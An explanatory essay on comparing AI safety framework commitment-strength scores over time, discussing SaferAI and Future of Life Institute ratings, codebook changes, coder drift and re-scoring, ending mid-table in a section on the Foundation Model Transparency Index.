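# Comparing commitment-strength scores over time when AI safety frameworks and scoring codebooks change

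## What a commitment-strength score is and why a change in it is ambiguous

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Several groups of researchers score these documents, and part of what they score is commitment strength, or how firmly the text binds the company that wrote it. Tracking this score over time could help show whether companies are tightening or loosening their commitments. But companies rewrite their frameworks and researchers rewrite their scoring rules, often within the same year, and either can change the score.

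### Safety frameworks and their wording

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more have since joined them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no published framework at three large developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

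*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components of a framework. First, the company identifies how a model could lead to catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which the danger would become unacceptable. Second, it explains how it will test whether a model is near a threshold. Third, it specifies the safeguards required at each level of capability and the red lines at which it would stop training or deploying a model. Fourth, it states who will make sure that it keeps these commitments.

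Each component breaks down into provisions. A provision is one identifiable commitment that specifies who will do what, under which condition and with which exceptions. Changing a few small words can greatly alter what a provision requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give an example from Google DeepMind in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In one version of its framework, the company wrote that a safety case (a structured argument that a model poses acceptable risk) "will be updated", and in the next that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". If the company then left a safety case unchanged for a year, whatever its tests found, it would have broken a promise under the older wording, and an outsider could point that out, but under the newer wording it would probably have done nothing wrong.

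Wording also has legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, but it is hard to see how a company could violate a statement that it "may consider" a measure.

A commitment-strength score measures a framework's text, not the company's conduct, so a firmly worded framework doesn't show that a company is safe. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public report on a model's abilities and test results). A company may also have decent reasons to avoid firm commitments while nobody knows which safeguards will work.

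### How a codebook turns text into a score

Coders, the people who score a text, work from a codebook of written items, scoring levels, weights and rules of evidence. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, used a codebook with 65 criteria that they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They applied it to all twelve frameworks and published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

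Take criterion 2.1.1.1, on whether the company defines its risk tolerance "at least qualitatively" for all risks. Risk tolerance here means the most risk that the company is willing to accept. Coders look for a clear and explicit statement of it in each area of risk, perhaps as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons. A scenario described in words is enough. They then choose one of seven levels:

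| Score | What the coder found |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the matter |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | A partial treatment, sparse and underdeveloped |
| 50% | A moderate treatment, with important gaps |
| 75% | A substantial treatment, with minor gaps |
| 90% | A comprehensive and mature treatment |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Meta got 75% on this criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent in each of its risk areas. xAI got 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but does not state a tolerance for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and expressly declines to set a tolerance for the risk that a model pursues aims of its own. xAI scored lower than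 Meta despite giving a figure because this criterion is about covering every risk. Two neighbouring criteria deal with numerical tolerances, but they require a probability, which xAI does not supply.

The scores then pass through several layers of weights. Criterion 2.1.1.1 makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which makes up 80% of a broader score for setting a tolerance. That broader score makes up 35% of the dimension called risk analysis and evaluation, and each of the four dimensions makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion is therefore worth about 2.3% of the total, and the gap between Google DeepMind's 10% and Meta's 75% on it comes to about 1.5 points out of 100. The summary table puts the two companies' totals at 20% and 21%, so a single judgment on this criterion is enough to reverse their order.

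The total measures both how firm a text's commitments are and how much detail it gives. Stelling and colleagues score discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" lower than "we will", but their seven levels mostly describe how fully a text treats a subject. A developer that softened its verbs while adding pages of description might well keep its score. Scores also depend on whether a commitment is present, not on how good it is. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold precisely, even if the threshold is far too high to be useful.

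Other researchers have built different codebooks for the same documents. Alaga and colleagues propose seven unweighted criteria, each graded from A to F. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its section on safety frameworks but has its own panel of experts do the grading. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scores the two almost equally. Commitment strength has no natural unit, so a score has meaning only together with the codebook behind it, which makes scores hard to compare over time.

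### What can move a score between waves

A wave is one round of scoring, with its own date, texts, codebook and coders. In its July 2026 wave, the Future of Life Institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+ and left Anthropic's at C+. The same report lists both companies among those that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause development unilaterally. These results are compatible because the overall grade averages six domains, several of which have little to do with frameworks. But a reader who took the grade as a measure of how strongly these companies have committed themselves would draw the wrong conclusion about both.

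The most obvious reason for a score to change is that the framework's text has changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is the fifth version since September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the governance research institute GovAI, describes it as a substantial update. If nothing about the scoring changed, a new score would reflect only the new text.

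Scoring codebooks rarely stay the same. Researchers change the items and even the scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes earlier SaferAI ratings that had a maximum of 5, whereas the current ones go up to 100%. The Future of Life Institute changed less in 2026, keeping 35 indicators and adding two. Weights can also change, even without an announcement. The Institute fixes no weights within a domain and lets each reviewer decide what matters most. If reviewers came to care more about pause commitments between one edition and the next, grades would shift even though the written rules stayed the same.

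A score can also change because the rules about which evidence coders may use have changed. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Stelling and colleagues use only the frameworks, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once, and because the older rule favored companies that publish a lot. They mention Anthropic's work on open-ended red teaming, which means attacking a model to discover risks that nobody had listed in advance. Anthropic described the practice in a 2022 paper, so a coder could give credit for it under the older rule. Now a coder can do so only if the practice also appears in the framework, so the score can fall even if the company has changed nothing.

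Scores can also change because of the coders. In Stelling and colleagues' study, one researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed the results. They concede that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage counts as "partially" or "moderately" addressing a criterion, a difference of 25 points on that item. Their paper also reports G42's governance score inconsistently, as 38% in the summary table and 42% in the appendix. A gap of that size between two waves of scoring would look like a real change in the company's commitments. Over a longer period, scores can also shift through coder drift, a gradual change in how strictly coders apply an unchanged codebook, which the written rules don't reveal.

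An average can also change because the set of companies changes. The Future of Life Institute added the French developer Mistral in 2026, and Mistral came last with 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. The mean score is 1.27 for all nine companies and 1.39 without Mistral, so including Mistral lowers the average by 0.12 even though the other companies' scores are the same.

Several of these things changed at once in a neighbouring project, which scores how much AI companies disclose about their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and they read this as a deterioration in transparency. But they had also redesigned the set of 100 indicators, scored some companies for the first time, and gathered the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, whereas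 in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the change in membership, and six of those companies still fell, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). The new indicators and the new way of gathering evidence could still have affected those scores. The most convincing evidence of real decline is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of codebook can't explain. So some of the fall is real, but we don't know how much of the 18 points it accounts for.

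### Splitting a published change in two

A little notation makes the problem precise. Write S(codebook, text) for the score that a codebook yields on a text, and for now let "codebook" stand for everything on the scorers' side, coders included. The published change between two waves is S(new, new) − S(old, old). Adding and subtracting S(old, new), the score of the new text under the old codebook, gives:

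S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)]

The first bracket, the text effect, is the change in score when only the text changes. The second, the codebook effect, is the change in score when only the codebook changes. The equation requires no assumptions because it holds whatever the four scores are.

Now take an invented developer whose framework has gone through one rewrite, while the researchers revised their codebook once:

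| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Old codebook | 40 | 34 |
| New codebook | 55 | 46 |

The researchers published a score of 40 in the first wave and 46 in the second, a gain of 6 points. Under the old codebook, the second framework would have scored 34, so the text effect is 34 − 40 = −6 and the codebook effect is 46 − 34 = +12. The developer weakened its framework, but the published score rose because the new codebook gives the same text a higher score.

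One could equally well change the codebook first and the text second, going through S(new, old) instead:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The codebook effect is now 55 − 40 = +15 and the text effect is 46 − 55 = −9, which again sum to +6. Each row of the table is a like-for-like comparison, in which both texts are scored with the same codebook, rules of evidence and standard of judgment. The later text is weaker in both rows, by 6 points in one and 9 in the other.

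The disagreement arises because the codebook revision changed the weight of a commitment that the developer also changed. Suppose the developer changed only its pause commitment, and its score on that item fell from 75% to 25%. If the item carries 12% of the total under the old codebook, the total falls by 50 × 0.12 = 6 points. If the researchers raised the weight to 18%, it falls by 50 × 0.18 = 9 points. The extra 3 points come from the heavier weight and the lower item score together, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction disappears only when the new codebook changes the old and new texts' scores by the same amount, and here it raised the old text's score by 15 points and the new text's by 12.

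So both figures are correct. The text is 6 points weaker by the standard the researchers used when the developer made its original commitments, and 9 points weaker by the standard they use today.

Averaging the two gives a text effect of −7.5 and a codebook effect of +13.5. (Game theorists call the result of this rule, averaging over every possible order, the Shapley value.) The average relies on several assumptions. It treats a point under the old codebook as equal to a point under the new one. It attributes half of the interaction to the developer and half to the researchers, though nothing in the four scores supports an even split. It also gives the old codebook equal weight, which is odd if the researchers replaced it because they had come to think it was wrong. And it can hide a disagreement about direction. If a rewrite gained 4 points under one codebook and lost 4 under the other,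 the average would be zero, even though the text's score changed under both.

Real cases are more complicated than a two-by-two table. To separate the effects of changes in the text, the items, the weights, the rules of evidence and the coders, researchers would need 32 scores for a single company, and they could introduce the five changes in 120 different orders. Even the two-by-two table is usually missing two of its four scores, because researchers tend to publish only the 40 and the 46. Four approaches deal with the missing scores in different ways.

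- Fixing the codebook means scoring every new text by the old rules, which supplies the 34.
- Re-scoring, also called recoding or backcasting, means applying the new codebook to the old version of the framework, which supplies the 55.
- Linking, or bridging, means estimating statistically what a score under one codebook would have been under the other, often with the help of anchor items, which researchers keep unchanged in both.
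- Declaring a break in series means telling readers that scores on either side of a given date are not directly comparable, and reporting the changes in a correspondence table, which matches each provision in the old text to its successor or records that it has none.

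## The case for keeping the codebook fixed

In the invented example, the published score rose by 6 points while the developer's framework grew weaker, because the researchers had changed their codebook between waves. They could have avoided the confusion by keeping the codebook fixed. If the items, scoring levels, weights and rules of evidence all stay the same, a change in score can come only from the text or from the coders. Researchers can then compare the new score directly with the old one, without estimating anything or going back to the old document.

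Keeping the codebook fixed also helps prevent bias. Researchers who revise a codebook have usually read the new frameworks first, and they probably have opinions about which companies are backsliding. Those opinions can influence the revision even if the researchers are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks a company has greatly weakened its framework will find it natural to add an item on the provision the company removed, or to give an existing item more weight, and each change will look reasonable on its own. Researchers who wrote a codebook before the new frameworks existed can't have fitted it to them. Medical researchers register the outcomes they plan to measure before a trial begins for much the same reason.

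Fixed criteria also protect scorers from accusations of favoritism. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and it then ranked G42 third of twelve companies. If SaferAI now revised its criteria and G42 rose, critics could say the revision was meant to favor G42. If the criteria stay the same, critics have to find fault with the original criteria or the scoring, and SaferAI has published its reasoning for both.

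### xAI's rewritten framework

SaferAI comes closest to this approach in practice. Its researchers say they keep their method fixed so that they can track companies as their frameworks change. The series effectively starts in July 2025, because the 2024 ratings drew on a wider range of documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) confirms that the July release already had 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%, though the wording of individual criteria may have changed since then.

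xAI provided an early test. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August, while SaferAI was still working on its study. SaferAI re-scored the criteria that the rewrite affected and then reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency.

In the draft, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it wrote only that it "may also provide" vetted red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications, a weak promise to share documents that does not cover testing. Elsewhere, xAI replaced "would" with "may". In the draft, the company would notify law enforcement "immediately", but in the final version it wrote "we may notify". SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for third-party verification of safeguards, third-party replication of tests, auditing, escalation procedures and sharing information with outside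 bodies. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds after releasing Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded them.

A fixed codebook works best in a case like this. SaferAI had criteria on outside testing and escalation before August, so nobody can accuse it of inventing them to punish xAI, and a reader can check each lowered score against two quotations.

However, SaferAI's comparison of the two versions lists the criteria on which xAI's scores fell but doesn't give the scores before and after. It also numbers external auditor involvement 4.3.1, while the rest of the study uses 4.3.1 for internal audit and 4.3.2 for external audit, so a reader can't be sure which of the two scores fell.

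### Why the totals hardly moved

SaferAI's totals from July 2025 and from the March 2026 version of its study look like this for five companies:

| Company | July 2025 | March 2026 | New version scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

The last column is based on SaferAI's statement that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during its analysis. Anthropic's version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed, so the 34% score is for version 2.2, from May 2025.

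xAI fell by 2 points, as one would expect. But Anthropic and Meta each fell by 1 point although SaferAI scored no new version of their frameworks. SaferAI may have adjusted their scores during its consistency review, or the change may be mostly rounding, since a move from 34.5 to 34.4 would appear as a drop from 35 to 34. Rounding also means that xAI's true fall could be anywhere between 1 and 3 points. So the totals alone are poor evidence that xAI weakened its framework. The quotations and the item scores are much better evidence.

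Google DeepMind's unchanged 20% is more surprising, because SaferAI lists five ways in which the company weakened its text, including vaguer danger thresholds and the softer wording on safety cases. The score held steady partly because the five changes affected only four of the 65 criteria. An average criterion counts for 1/65 of the total, or about 1.5%, so losing 25 points on each of the four would have lowered Google DeepMind's total by 4 × 25 × 0.015, or about 1.5 points.

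Google DeepMind may well have lost less than that. SaferAI still gives it 75% on whether a company monitors its safeguards after release, the highest score of any company. SaferAI bases this score partly on the softened sentence about safety cases, which it also cites as a weakening. The earlier wording can't have scored more than 100%, so Google DeepMind lost at most 25 points on this criterion, or about 0.4 points of its total score if the criterion has an average weight.

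Google DeepMind probably gained points elsewhere, most likely for wider coverage, though SaferAI doesn't list the gains. The company is the only one of the twelve to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company's updated framework with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and the company's internal use of its models. If so, the framework scored 20% both times even though the later version covers more subjects in less binding language. A fixed codebook puts both totals on the same scale, but a gain in breadth can still cancel a loss in firmness.

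Readers also need to allow for plain bookkeeping errors. SaferAI's summary table and its discussion of the results agree on the governance scores, but its detailed governance table differs by one point for four companies:

| Company | Summary table and discussion | Detailed governance table |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25% | 24% |
| Amazon | 21% | 22% |
| Naver | 18% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 11% |

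Three of the four figures are lower in the detailed table and one is higher, so rounding down in one table wouldn't explain them all. G42's score for internal audit is also 25% in one passage and 10% in another. My guess is that some figures were left over from an earlier scoring pass, which would produce this pattern. SaferAI's researchers repeated their scoring until few disagreements remained. A one-point change between waves means little until the scorers publish a single, dated score sheet for each wave.

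### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has a longer series, with four editions of its AI Safety Index published since 2024. In the latest edition, the institute explains that it keeps its indicators largely stable to track how companies change. The first edition covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic has received a C+ in every edition since, scoring 2.64 in Summer 2025, 2.67 in Winter 2025 and 2.66 in Summer 2026.

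That stability is odd, because the Institute's reviewers complained in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening or voiding their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat rather than the grades.

Part of the reason is that the overall score averages six domains, so losing a full grade on safety frameworks, say from B to C, would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by only about 0.17. In the risk assessment domain, the Institute expressly grades what companies have done, not what they have promised. Anthropic's domain grades also moved in opposite directions between the last two editions, falling from B to C+ on risk assessment and from A- to B+ on information sharing, but rising one step in each of the other four domains.

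One of those four was safety frameworks. The grades for that domain, from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 scorecard and its Summer 2026 report, are more informative than the totals:

| Company | Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
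| xAI | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The reviewers raised even Anthropic's grade for its framework in the same report in which the Institute told the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. The Institute describes the framework as comparatively detailed, praises its commitments to third-party audits, and notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A reviewer could reasonably have decided that these improvements outweighed the lost pledge. If so, the grade measures the framework's overall quality, and readers can't use it to determine how strong the commitments are.

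The Institute kept the same four framework indicators in both editions, so new items can't explain the change. But it doesn't fix the weights within a domain. Suppose two reviewers both give a framework 3.0 on three indicators and 1.0 on the fourth, which includes the pause pledge. If the first reviewer weights all four equally, the grade is 2.5, a C+. If the second gives the fourth indicator only a tenth of the weight, the grade is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.8, a B-. Seven reviewers graded the 2026 edition. The Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a grade changed because the company did or because reviewers used different weights.

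Defenders of a fixed codebook can fairly reply that the Index never had one. Its list of indicators is nearly fixed, but their position requires more than that. If the weights had been fixed, the reviewers would at least have had to show which indicators rose enough to make up for the pledge.

### Coder drift

Even if the weights and items stay fixed, scores can drift because coders' standards can change. SaferAI gives 75% to a "substantial" treatment with minor gaps, and what a coder considers substantial depends on what else they have read. If frameworks get longer every year, a treatment that looked substantial in 2025 may look moderate in 2027 and get 50% under the same rule. Scores could also drift upward if coders read so many frameworks full of "may" that they stop noticing the word.

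Coder drift is the most serious weakness in the basic argument for a fixed codebook, because it looks just like a change in the text. If all companies' scores fall together, the industry may be retreating or the coders may be getting stricter. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions of the Index, seven scored lower and only Meta scored higher, but we can't tell why from the scores alone.

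SaferAI has two protections against inconsistent scoring. It publishes its reasoning, which later coders can study as worked examples before they start, and this should help a good deal. Its reviewers also check for consistency between companies, but this check works only within a wave and can make scores less comparable between waves. If reviewers read a new framework and then adjust every other company's scores to match, scores will shift even for companies that did nothing.

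A better check is hidden repeat scoring. The researchers mix some old frameworks in with the new ones, remove names and dates, and ask the coders to score everything without knowing which is which. Since the old texts haven't changed, any consistent difference between their old and new scores is drift. Suppose the coders score the old texts an average of 3 points lower than the first time, and a company's new framework scores 5 points lower than its old one did originally. The researchers would attribute 3 of the 5 points to the coders and 2 to the company.

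The number of old frameworks researchers need to rescore depends on how much coders' scores vary. Suppose a coder's score on one item typically varies by 12 points from one occasion to another, about half a step in the middle of SaferAI's scale. If the errors are independent and the 65 items carry equal weight, the total varies by 12/√65, or about 1.5 points. The difference between two totals varies by √2 times as much, or about 2.1 points, so rescoring one framework would provide very little evidence about a drift of 1 or 2 points. Rescoring twelve would reduce the uncertainty in the average drift to 2.1/√12, or about 0.6 points, which is precise enough to be useful.

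But the correction removes only the drift that all texts share. The score change for any one company would still be uncertain by about 2 points, as much as xAI's score fell. Reducing this uncertainty requires several independent coders per text. SaferAI's unequal weights would make the random error somewhat larger than in this calculation, as would errors shared across items, such as those of a coder who scores everything harshly.

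A uniform correction can also be wrong. Coders may have become stricter only about discretionary verbs. Subtracting 3 points from every framework's score would then overcorrect for a firmly worded framework and undercorrect for a vague one. The researchers would have to estimate the drift separately for groups of items.

Coders also must not know which documents are repeats, which is difficult when there are only a dozen or so well-known ones. Anyone who works in the field would recognize Anthropic's policy without its name. Researchers could give coders single passages instead of whole frameworks, but a passage can leave out an exception that appears three pages later. They could also recruit coders who have never read the originals, though new coders bring their own standards.

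Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework in either of the last two editions of the Index, so their grades provide an unplanned check on whether scoring in the safety frameworks domain has drifted. Z.ai got a D- both times. That is mildly reassuring, but it is only one company's grade, and the Institute says it largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than anything Z.ai has written.

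### When an item loses its subject

Better procedure can reduce coder drift, but it is harder to deal with a developer removing what an item measures. In its early policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment. GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do.

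One criterion in SaferAI's codebook is whether a company has a clear policy of halting development when it can't achieve the required safeguards. SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 50% on this criterion. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also got 50%, and no company scored higher. A fixed codebook works well here because the criterion describes a function rather than a named mechanism, so it still applies after a company rewrites its policy. If the new version drops the commitment to halt, the score should fall, however good the company's reasons were.

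But if this criterion has an average weight, a fall from 50% to zero would lower the total by only 50 × 0.015, or about 0.8 points out of 100. That is less than the 1-point drop in Anthropic's published total between July 2025 and March 2026, which came before SaferAI had scored version 3.0. Three of the four companies that scored 50% on this criterion are on the Institute's 2026 list of companies that weakened or voided their pledges. Readers would learn more about those pledges from a separately published series for this one criterion than from any total.

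Other items don't survive so easily. Imagine a codebook with an item on whether a company specifies safeguards for its fourth safety level, and a company that replaces its numbered levels with a different system. The coders now have three options, and the choice can matter more than anything in the text. Say the item carries 10% of the weight and scored 75% before, while the other items average 40% in both waves:

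| Rule for an item with no subject | Old total | New total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | 43.5 | 36.0 | −7.5 |
| Leave it out and spread its weight over the rest | 43.5 | 40.0 | −3.5 |
| Carry the last score forward | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0 |

Scoring a missing item as zero is right if the company has stopped dealing with a danger that remains, but unfair if it now deals with that danger in another way. Leaving the item out avoids that unfairness but rewards a company for deleting its weakest subjects, because doing so raises its average. Carrying the old score forward credits the company for text it has withdrawn, and I can't think of a good reason to do that except to cover a short gap between documents. Scorers need to write down their rule before they see the new text. Otherwise they will have discretion over the missing items, which a fixed codebook was supposed to remove.

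A scale also can't record changes beyond its lowest and highest scores. SaferAI's scale has this problem at the bottom, where nine of the twelve companies score 0% on having an executive risk officer and all twelve score 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. If one of them later reserved the right to suppress such findings, its score would stay at 0%. The top of the scale isn't a problem yet, because the best company scores 34% and a company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would still score only 54%.

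### A fixed core with a supplement

Conversely, companies do new things that the old items don't cover. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The Institute had no indicator for this, so in Summer 2026 it added one, along with another on how companies respond to major safety incidents. Keeping the codebook strictly fixed would have ruled out both additions, which seems perverse when several companies had just changed course on something so important.

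Researchers can avoid choosing between a fixed codebook and an updated one by keeping a fixed core and putting new items in a supplement. They score the core in every wave with the same items, weights, evidence rules and rule for missing subjects, and use only the core score for comparisons over time. The supplement has its own score and starting date. Researchers don't add the two scores together, so a company's core score can't rise or fall because the scorers became interested in something new.

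The Institute did half of this. It kept its earlier indicators but added the two new ones to the domain on current harms, which went from seven indicators to nine, and graded the domain as a whole. Dropping that domain roughly removes the effect of the change. Converted to numbers, Anthropic's grades in the other five domains average 2.54 in Winter 2025 and 2.52 in Summer 2026, so the new indicators don't explain why the company's overall score stayed flat. These averages are rough because each letter grade covers a range of scores. The Institute could publish the exact figure for the original 35 indicators if its reviewers graded them separately.

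The core should consist mainly of items about functions, such as who can stop a deployment or what happens if safeguards fail, because these should last longer than items about one company's terminology. Companies will also learn to write for the core, especially if the scorers publish every criterion along with suggestions for improvement, as SaferAI does. This may be good when it leads a company to make a real commitment, but a company could also add a paragraph that satisfies the checklist without committing to anything, and SaferAI's coders would often have to give credit for it anyway.

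The core will also cover less and less of what matters. The Institute's old set still makes up 35 of the Index's 37 indicators. If it made up 35 of 70, core scores would still be comparable over time, but a steady score would be weak evidence of how companies were behaving.

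## The case for revising the codebook and re-scoring old versions

Researchers who keep a codebook fixed will keep missing whatever it leaves out. Wan and colleagues note that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI designates harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A codebook from 2023 might have no item on harmful manipulation. Researchers using such a codebook would give Google DeepMind no credit for adding the risk to its framework, and would not lower the score of a company that ignored it.

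The alternative is to revise the codebook as knowledge of the risks improves, and then re-score every earlier version of every framework.

Re-scoring is possible because old frameworks survive. A coder can ask a new question of a 2023 document, whereas a pollster can't go back and ask a new question of people in 2023. Re-scoring also avoids most coder drift, since the same coders read the old and new texts in the same few weeks. And it lets researchers raise their standards once companies have learned to satisfy the old ones, which they can't do with a fixed core.

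### How the Human Development Index handles revisions

The best-known precedent is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. UNDP changed the index several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024). The paper adds that the HDI remains one of the most trusted indices of its kind.

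UNDP handles these changes by recalculating earlier years' values with the current method and the latest data, and its reports include a table of the resulting trends. The table in the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2014* (2014) goes back to 1980.

UNDP also tells readers not to compare figures from different reports. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the gap between two editions combines revised data, changed methods and real change in people's lives, so readers should use only the trends table in the latest report. *Human Development Indices and Indicators* (2018) calls comparisons with earlier reports "misleading" and treats changes in the third decimal place as insignificant. Under this rule, readers should not compare the invented developer's 40 in the first report with its 46 in the second. The second report would instead print the re-scored 55 beside the 46.

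UNDP can recalculate its indices more easily than a scorer can re-score a framework, because UNDP only has to do arithmetic once it has the data, while re-scoring requires a fresh judgment on every item. UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* page offers the full series with its components and worksheets for calculating the indices. Re-scoring is easier in another respect, because the wording of Anthropic's 2023 policy will never change, whereas statistical agencies keep revising their figures for past years.

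Revising the codebook often would still wear people out. When UNDP (2014) fixed the HDI's maximum goalposts, the values at which a country gets the maximum score, it hoped to keep them for at least five years. Framework scorers could likewise save up their changes and make them all at once every few years.

### Re-scoring step by step

A careful re-scoring would go roughly like this:

1. Archive every version of every framework, with its date and a copy of any public document it relies on. Drafts such as xAI's are worth keeping too.
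2. Revise the codebook and freeze it before anyone scores a text. The frozen version should include the weights, the rules of evidence and a rule for old texts that could not have addressed a new item. Outsiders should review it, because the people revising it have read both the old and the new frameworks and might choose items that produce the trend they expect.
3. Remove company names, dates and telltale labels where the text still makes sense without them. Ask coders afterwards which documents they recognized.
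4. Mix old and new texts in random order, and score one item at a time across all of them. Bommasani and colleagues tried to hold all developers to the same standard on each indicator, and this extends the idea across years. If coders become stricter halfway through, the random order spreads the effect over old and new texts alike.
5. Have two coders score each text independently and settle their disagreements before they learn which text is which.
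6. Publish the whole new series beside the old one, item by item, with the codebook version attached to every score.

Researchers also need to treat companies' replies about old and new frameworks alike. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores and let them correct or add to the record, which raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average. If researchers accepted replies only about new frameworks, scores could rise by about that much even if the frameworks had not improved.

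If each of SaferAI's twelve companies had published three versions, re-scoring them all would take 2,340 judgments, compared with 780 for one version each, and researchers would have to repeat the work the next time the codebook changed. Researchers who can't do this much scoring can re-score a sample and estimate the rest statistically, with less certainty.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

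The closest documented case is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has had three editions since 2023. It measures disclosure rather than the strength of companies' commitments. In 2025, a company could earn a point for publishing its risk thresholds, however weakly it promised to act on them. But the index faced the same comparison problem, and it published enough detail for others to see how each change affected the scores.

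*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later versions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. The second edition, published in May 2024, kept all 100 indicators and the threshold for earning each point to allow direct comparison. The mean score rose from 37 to 58.

Bommasani and colleagues changed how they gathered evidence between the two rounds. In 2023 they searched the internet for what companies had published, while in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report addressing every indicator. Information that companies disclosed for the first time in the 2024 round added 14.2 points to the average. Without those points the 2024 mean would have been about 44, so roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise came from these new disclosures. Three companies were scored on the same AI model both times. OpenAI's GPT-4 gained 1 point and Meta's Llama 2 gained 6, while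 AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 went from 25 to 75.

The rise in scores shows that the public learned new things, but it is much weaker evidence that companies had chosen to become more open. The researchers recorded which points came from new information, so anyone can subtract those points to estimate what the 2024 scores would have been under the 2023 rules of evidence. The estimate is rough, partly because the two editions covered different sets of companies.

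In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators as well. They kept 9 of the 100 unchanged, derived 36 by modifying, splitting or merging earlier ones, and wrote 55 new ones. The mean score fell to 40.7. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, describes this as a 17-point decrease. The university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), put the decline in its headline and mentioned the new criteria further down. UNDP's approach would have been to tell readers not to compare the two means.

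Much of the fall has nothing to do with any company's behavior. Five of the developers from 2024 dropped out and four new ones came in, and the published scores show what difference that made:

| Group of developers | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
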